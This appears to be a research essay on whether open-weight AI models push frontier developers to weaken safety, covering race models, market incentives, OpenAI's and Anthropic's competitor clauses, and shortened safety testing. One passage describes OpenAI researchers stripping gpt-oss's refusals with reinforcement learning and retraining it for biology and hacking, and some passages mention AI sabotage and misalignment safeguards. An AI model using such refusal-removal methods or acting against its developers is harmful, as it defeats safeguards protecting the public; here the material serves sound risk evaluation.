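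A reader's comment on the post uses invented numbers to show how small a developer's marginal risk can look when the total risk is very high. In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI system, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The probability of disaster is about 89%. Without the third developer it would still be 86%, so that developer could truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points. The same problem arises with any harm that several companies could each cause alone.

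Defenders of marginal risk assessment reply that the problem is the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, so ten small increases in risk are measured together as one large increase. Developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they share no common baseline.

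The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly proposes that a company or regulator should first decide how much total risk is tolerable and only then compare models with one another. It adds that the baseline need not keep rising, since better defences can hold marginal risk down even as models improve. Williams and colleagues mention a rule of this sort in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Each comparison can therefore keep or raise the standard, but not lower it.

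This reply works if someone sets the limit and enforces it. Williams and colleagues say biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if others already have it, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation. AI developers mostly choose their own baselines and judge the results themselves.

The two baselines are also useful for different questions. An analyst estimating how much harm a refusal prevents this year has to count the open-weight models that people can already download, even if their release was regrettable, because leaving them out would exaggerate the benefit. Deciding whether the total risk is acceptable requires a limit that does not change when another company publishes a model. One company's refusal can therefore prevent little additional harm even when the total risk is intolerable, and that small benefit may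 be a reason to ask more of other developers as well.

The formula shows how much a refusal's effect can depend on those other developers. Suppose there are two equally capable closed models, and 90% of the people blocked by one go on to try the other. If only the first company blocks 90% of harmful requests, it prevents just 9% of the harm from the people who come to it first, because most of those it blocks succeed with the other model. If both companies do so, and the second block is as reliable as the first, they prevent 82%. Each company acting alone would see little benefit from its safeguard, although the two safeguards together would prevent most of the harm. Two closed developers could put both safeguards in place at any time by changing their services. But if the second model is open-weight, misusers can keep using the unprotected version for as long as it is good enough for their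 purpose.

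## What does economic theory predict about developers' safety choices?

The prediction depends on how safety precautions affect a developer's business. If precautions slow the developer down in a race, a close rival gives it a reason to take fewer. If safety is a feature that customers pay for, a cheap open-weight rival may force the developer to lower its prices without affecting its precautions. Both could be true of the same company, because filtering requests, testing a model for a month and halting training affect its business differently.

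### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended. If the system works, the winner gets a payoff of 1, but if it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

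Armstrong and colleagues call the hostility between teams "enmity". When a rival succeeds, a team's payoff is 1 minus the enmity, so at an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each team knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.7 (1.5 − 0.8). The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it almost a 50% chance of the full prize. Staying behind is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so the follower overtakes.

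The leader therefore has to be less careful. At a safety level of 0.6 its score is 0.9, and the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level. Winning at that safety level would be worth 0.3 to the follower, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

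When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If enmity rose to 1, the same lead would give a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

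| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams raise the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability, which leaves the leader less room for caution. Information also raises the risk, because teams that know they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but further information does not always increase it. For example, if capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

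### How well does the race fit this market?

In the race model, a developer's lead over its open-weight rivals corresponds roughly to their capability lag of a few months. When capabilities are publicly known, only the closest rival affects the leader's safety. If one closed competitor is 0.3 behind and an open-weight developer is 0.7 behind, the leader chooses the same safety level whether or not the open-weight developer exists. In this model, a closed American competitor therefore affects a frontier developer's caution more than a Chinese company that is further back.

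A more distant rival could set the limit on the leader's safety if it were more hostile than the closer one. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but suppose the closed competitor has an enmity of 0.4 and the more distant open-weight developer has an enmity of 1. The closed competitor would then try to overtake only if the leader's safety was above 0.75 (0.3 / 0.4), while the open-weight developer would try at anything above 0.7, so the limit would be 0.7.

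The trailing companies may have the strongest reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. In the simplest version of its game, each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for everyone to be unsafe, and above about 92% it is for everyone to be safe. In between, either outcome can last, and which one does depends heavily on what each player expects of the others.

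The assumption of a single prize for the winner is harder to defend. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also note that AI development may be a permanent contest to stay ahead. Use of both open-weight and closed models grew after DeepSeek released R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

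In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. Arriving early improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing the prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize depends half as much on arriving early, they take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The 75% is a scenario assumption, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

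Published weights complicate the race further. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. In practice, only some developers publish their weights, so closed developers can study those of Kimi K3 while Moonshot cannot download theirs. Gan accepts that delays and private research would restore some of the competition, and does not consider what happens when published findings reach foreign rivals.

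### When safety is worth paying for

Drug makers also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for their failures. They consider these pressures weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

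Reputation can still matter more than speed if carelessness is likely to be discovered. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a game in which developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a careless developer that is found out earns nothing in that round. Suppose precautions cost 10% of the market's value and skipping them makes a developer 50% faster. Against one careful rival, a careful developer earns 40% of the market's value (half the market, minus the cost of precautions), while a careless one earns 60% if it isn't found out. Carelessness therefore earns more on average only if the chance of being found out is below one in three. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation covers a single round and leaves out the risk of disaster.

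*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at a provider that sells access to its AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The businesses suffer when the chatbot behaves badly, so they will pay more for a safer one. Tsoy finds that an open-weight alternative reduces the provider's fees but does not change how much the provider invests in safety.

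In a simplified example, a customer gains $100 by using a closed model instead of the best alternative, and the provider and customer split this gain equally. Safety work that saves the customer another $10 in accidents lets the provider charge $5 more. If a good open-weight model then reduces the customer's gain from the closed model to $40, the provider's share falls from $50 to $20, but the same safety work still adds $5 to it. The provider earns less but has the same financial incentive to do the work.

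The provider in the example also has a reason to invest too little in safety, because it pays for the whole improvement but collects half of its value. The result no longer holds if the customer leaves or if fees fall too low for the provider to stay in business. Tsoy finds that customers who move to an open-weight model generally end up with less total investment in safety, because they lose the provider's share of the work.

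In Tsoy's basic case, business customers bear the full cost of accidents. If some of that liability moves to the provider, the provider raises its price to cover it and nothing else changes. Additional liability leads to more safety work if that work can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the lost profit may reduce investment.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which limits how far the result applies to frontier safety policies. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give patients dangerous advice, but it has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops another customer from building a weapon.

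Closed developers can also avoid competing on price alone. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that users keep paying several times the price of open models for closed ones, and that downloadable models poorly serve customers who need an accountable supplier. A closed developer could focus on those customers and offer them its most capable models with close supervision. Strict safeguards would then be part of what it sells, although customers would value reliability and fewer false positives more than protection for third parties.

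### Use restrictions

Adding a safety classifier to a finished model hardly delays the next model, so the race model predicts little about that choice. The main drawback for the developer is lost customers, and the main private benefit is avoiding blame. A developer escapes blame for an attack carried out with someone else's model, even if the damage is just as great. It may therefore keep a refusal even when the earlier displacement formula implies that the refusal prevents very little harm.

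Economic theory predicts that after a strong open-weight release, closed developers will cut prices, give more verified users access and block fewer harmless requests before they let more dangerous requests through. If they weaken protections, they would probably start in areas such as hacking, where open-weight models are good and the victims aren't the developers' customers. They would probably keep rules against bad medical advice and abusive answers, because their own customers want those rules.

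It would count against this prediction if a developer loosened its rules equally in every area, loosened them before a comparable open-weight model existed, or let more attacks through without changing its prices. To check, an outsider would have to send the developer's models the same harmful and legitimate requests before and after each change.

### Pre-release testing

Testing fits the race model better, because every week of it delays a launch. Customers also see little of this work, so they cannot easily reward a company for doing more. Under that model, developers would spend less time testing models of similar capability when their nearest rival is closer. They would cut tests for rare catastrophes before tests for faults that customers would notice, unless a law set a minimum.

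In the race model, an open-weight release should shorten a frontier developer's testing only if the release comes from its nearest rival or from a company about to take its customers. The model would be wrong about which rivals matter if testing times fell after open-weight launches but not after launches by closed-model developers that were closer competitors. It would be wrong about testing itself if testing times stayed the same or grew as rivals caught up. To measure testing times, outsiders would need to know when the frontier developer finished training each model and when it released it.

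A rule that requires more safety work could also lead developers to speed up their work on capabilities. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs put 75% into making their models more capable, up from 50%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but the extra capability work cancels part of the benefit. An evaluation of a testing rule should therefore cover the time between model generations as well as the weeks of testing.

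### Decisions to pause

Of these choices, a developer acting alone loses the most by pausing, because it gives up part of its lead while its rivals share the reduction in risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, the danger of a disaster grows as the leading firm's capability moves further ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

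When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may both race or both keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, and even this small loss is enough to make it race. When the danger is high, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

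Information has a different effect when firms choose repeatedly than when they choose only once. If a firm can see that its rival has exceeded the safe pace, it can speed up in response, and that threat helps keep both slow. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for longer. Publishing weights reveals a developer's released models but not the ones it is still training.

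These results suggest that a developer will pause alone mainly when its model has become alarming or has caused an incident, and usually for no longer than its lead over the nearest rival. A company one month ahead of a closed competitor and six months ahead of the open-weight developers would probably pause for weeks. A longer pause would require an agreement with its close rivals to stop too, and that agreement would have to include open-weight developers as they approached the frontier.

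If a developer paused for six months while a competitor one month behind kept racing, that would be strong evidence against this prediction. Evidence that open weights in particular discourage pauses would be harder to find. It would have to show pauses becoming shorter or rarer as open-weight models got closer to the frontier, while the leader's margin over its closed rivals and the danger of its own models stayed about the same.

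## What do developers' safety policies say about less careful competitors?

Parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower some of its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally, but still promises to delay its models in two situations that depend on its competitors. Neither company's clauses distinguish open-weight rivals from closed ones. A weakly protected open-weight model four months behind the frontier would let OpenAI relax its requirements only a little, but it could void a promise by Anthropic to match more careful rivals.

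### OpenAI's clause

*Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI's main safety policy, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two levels of capability for each area. A model with High capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

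The competitor clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives four conditions:

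1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
2. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support this claim.

OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The second condition is the most important. It is also the vaguest, because OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk.

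A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if the company doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each release are good enough. It considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not attach the four conditions to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a similar model was already available, and OpenAI might never announce it.

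Open-weight models affect OpenAI's choice of safeguards more than its decisions about which of its models count as dangerous. Although the baseline for choosing safeguards moves, OpenAI measures danger against a fixed one. To reach the High level in biology, a model must give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, however many capable models other developers have published since.

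OpenAI says that Meta's safety framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A developer that used today's tools as the baseline instead could stop tracking a danger once open-weight models had made it common.

### Has OpenAI used the clause?

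The third condition would require OpenAI to say publicly if it used the clause. OpenAI acknowledged no such adjustment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its August account of how its safeguards were changing. The changes it described tightened those safeguards: a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation of its research systems, and wider monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

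In the same August post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework but didn't mention the competitor clause or open-weight rivals, which left open whether the clause would survive. OpenAI was still using the framework's ratings in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now also required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development or release.

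### Relaxing a rule without the clause

A developer can also avoid a requirement by interpreting it narrowly. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. The safeguards were against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

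The framework gives some support to both sides. It lists misalignment safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, without mentioning autonomy. But the risk description next to that requirement refers to a model with "Long-range Autonomy". Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out the ambiguity in his April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ten months before the dispute.

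OpenAI also removed a subject from the framework in 2025, a change that did not depend on a less careful competitor. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, such as limits on political campaigning with its products.

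Even where a requirement clearly applies, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their objection in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, the competitor clause gives OpenAI little freedom it did not already have.

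The clause may still be useful because it requires disclosure. Stein-Perlman doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but he thinks a promise to say so publicly and provide evidence is better than no promise. He adds that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

When it began in September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other companies did.

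Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 rests on a collective action problem, one that no company can solve alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

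In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic writes that the situation in which a less careful rival overtakes it during a pause "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The same words appeared in version 3.0 in February, so Anthropic gave up the commitment because of a problem it expected but had not yet faced. Since July, individual developers have slowed down while others continued. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay at Anthropic in November.

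Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Government action on AI safety had been slow, and policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness.

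A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The announcement does not mention open-weight models or China. Anthropic said it had on its own, and at reasonable cost, introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had difficulty with safeguards for future models, so the policy rewrite is poor evidence that customers who disliked refusals forced it to loosen its rules.

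### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both for the four capabilities in version 3.4.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including classifiers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
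| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting and responding to threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
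| Automating the work of large research teams | Research better security, log and analyse AI development, test alignment and obtain outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research. The old commitment would have mattered most in these two areas, because safeguards are hardest to build there.

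The four capabilities do not include cyberattacks, so the classifiers that frustrated security researchers fall largely outside this part of the policy. Anthropic could loosen them without invoking any clause about competitors. OpenAI's framework does track cybersecurity, so OpenAI would need to justify a similar change under its own rules.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes further commitments that depend on its competitors:

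| Scenario | Conditions | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
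| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying a model |

The first two commitments have no effect until a model is "highly capable". In version 3.4, this means AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automated research has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, less demanding threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming difficult to rule out that the model had.

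The appendix contains no commitment for the case Anthropic fears most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would be free to pause in that case, and it revised the policy in April to make this clearer. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to do so.

If Anthropic continues in a dangerous situation partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the published assessment. The rules do not include a promise like OpenAI's to remain safer than the rival.

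### What would an open-weight model four months behind change?

An open-weight model that matches the closed frontier of four months ago and readily helps attackers could plausibly fall under OpenAI's clause because of its cybersecurity capability. The clause requires the model to have High or Critical capability but does not say how close to the frontier it must be. The UK AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High. However, GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks, and OpenAI's definition of High requires a model to remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI would have to decide whether success on short tasks was enough to meet that definition.

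The second condition would still prevent OpenAI from loosening its safeguards much. Its newest model would be four months ahead of the open-weight model, so removing the newest model's safeguards would give attackers help they could not get elsewhere. OpenAI could make a better case for loosening the safeguards on an older model that the open-weight model had already matched.

OpenAI could not easily use this rival to justify relaxing the safeguards on its Critical models. The clause's wording might allow it, because it refers to safeguards in a whole capability area. But by OpenAI's definition, a Critical model creates a kind of threat that a High model does not, so releasing one with weaker safeguards would probably increase the overall risk.

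The fourth condition would provide little protection if the rival's model were open-weight. OpenAI included the condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any working classifier on a closed service would be more protective. The condition would be much more demanding if the rival had a closed model with good classifiers.

Anthropic would have to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, because its plan for them does not depend on competitors. Its commitment to delay while it is in the lead might lapse if the open-weight developer would "soon" have a highly capable model. The policy does not define "soon", though four months probably qualifies. Even then, the open-weight developer would affect this commitment only if every closed competitor were further behind.

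An open-weight rival could matter most in the second scenario. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have highly capable models with strong safeguards, and a fourth company is four months away from publishing the weights of another highly capable model. Anthropic's commitment to match the other two applies only if every competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The fourth company could hardly show this, since attackers could remove its model's refusals and run it unmonitored. Anthropic might still match OpenAI and Google, but one careless open-weight developer would be enough to end its commitment to do so.

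Published weights could also strengthen an argument from marginal risk, which Anthropic defines as an argument that its own contribution is relatively small given the risks other systems "unavoidably" pose. A model that nobody can recall is an obvious example of such a system. The third scenario would not apply, because a weakly protected model has no better safeguard to copy.

These clauses affect only voluntary commitments and cannot release a company from a legal duty, even if its competitors have weaker safeguards. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It addresses those requirements in separate documents.

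### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics can point to the words "public commitment" in the earlier policy. A company that drops such a commitment before the hardest parts apply gives people less reason to trust its next one. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who says he is giving his own views, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He adds that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. His reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker one to people who relied on that impression.

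Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They hope competitors will adopt Anthropic's new public risk reports, but they worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Anthropic says the old rules also pushed it to develop better classifiers. A company has a strong reason to finish a safeguard if it cannot release its next model without one. Anthropic hopes to preserve some of that pressure by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. In April it reported that it had achieved two of the goals. But it can miss a public goal without delaying a model, so the new pressure is probably weaker.

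People also disagree about whether Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier to influence others. The company points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing to build powerful AI itself. He thinks it could set a good example from second place. Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. These sacrifices count in the company's favour, but they also suggest that it can sometimes slow down.

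Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how long a pause would last. A developer four months ahead of its open-weight rivals could stop for two months and still be ahead when it resumed, if they kept the same pace. Careless open-weight developers would not take the lead during such a pause, although a closed competitor might. The old policy could have required a much longer pause, because Anthropic might have had to wait for security measures that no company could build alone. The collective action problem is therefore a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a poor reason not to promise a short one. The first scenario in Anthropic's appendix ties a delay to the length of the company's lead, but only once a model is highly capable.

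## Have developers changed their safeguards because of open-weight rivals?

Open-weight rivals had a documented influence on two of OpenAI's decisions: publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and offering vetted security workers fewer restrictions from February 2026. Neither decision removed a safeguard from a closed model on general sale. Anthropic narrowed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, but said this was because its filters had been too broad. From August onwards OpenAI mostly tightened its rules, pausing training twice and cancelling a release, even though Chinese open-weight models were gaining users.

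### Shorter safety tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals it named were Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

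All three rivals are American. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so open-weight competition may have contributed, but the case is poor evidence that foreign models led to the shorter tests. It better fits the race model, in which a developer's closest competitors affect its caution most.

Automation can speed up a long list of test questions, but it helps less with a test in which researchers first retrain the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI published the results of such a test four months later, when it released gpt-oss.

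### The release of gpt-oss

Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. Soon after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, OpenAI promised an open-weight model for that summer, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The release is usually explained as an attempt to catch up with competitors, as in the title of The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025).

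OpenAI's new open models had both Chinese and American rivals, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*). Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values" (quoted in Fudzilla, *OpenAI throws open its models to keep pace with China*).

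Competition probably explains why OpenAI published an open-weight model, but the company still delayed the release twice. The first delay, in June, was for an unexpected research result. On 12 July, a few days before the new date, Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas (PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025)). The weights came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

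*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Other developers had usually measured how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after altering the model. The OpenAI researchers therefore altered gpt-oss-120b themselves. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

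The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version was trained to search the web and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

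The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High danger level, and of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It generally beat the Chinese models, though often only slightly. Its clearest lead over them was on a new test of 52 laboratory protocols, which scientists with doctorates had written from their own work and which are not available online. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search.

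Retraining helped much less with hacking. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would risk discovery on a live network.

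OpenAI cut some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss by about half, but this safeguard seems to have had little effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk without substantially advancing what was already possible.

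According to the paper, OpenAI also treated the comparison with existing models as more important than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little once the weights were public. The results contributed to the decision to publish. This is the most direct evidence in these cases that Chinese models affected an American developer's safety judgement.

However, gpt-oss also passed a test that did not depend on rivals. Even the altered version stayed below the High level, so OpenAI's framework would probably have allowed the release if no Chinese model had existed. The margin in biology was narrow, because the model performed close to o3 and OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed model, as High only weeks earlier. A harder case would be an open-weight model that reaches High but adds little to what rivals have already published. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series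 of small steps could lead to such a model.

The release did not start a regular practice. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described American open-weight releases as one-off events and said that the leading developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The institute wants more open-weight releases, but its account suggests that open-weight competition has had a limited effect on how the leading American developers distribute their models.

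### Fable 5's filters

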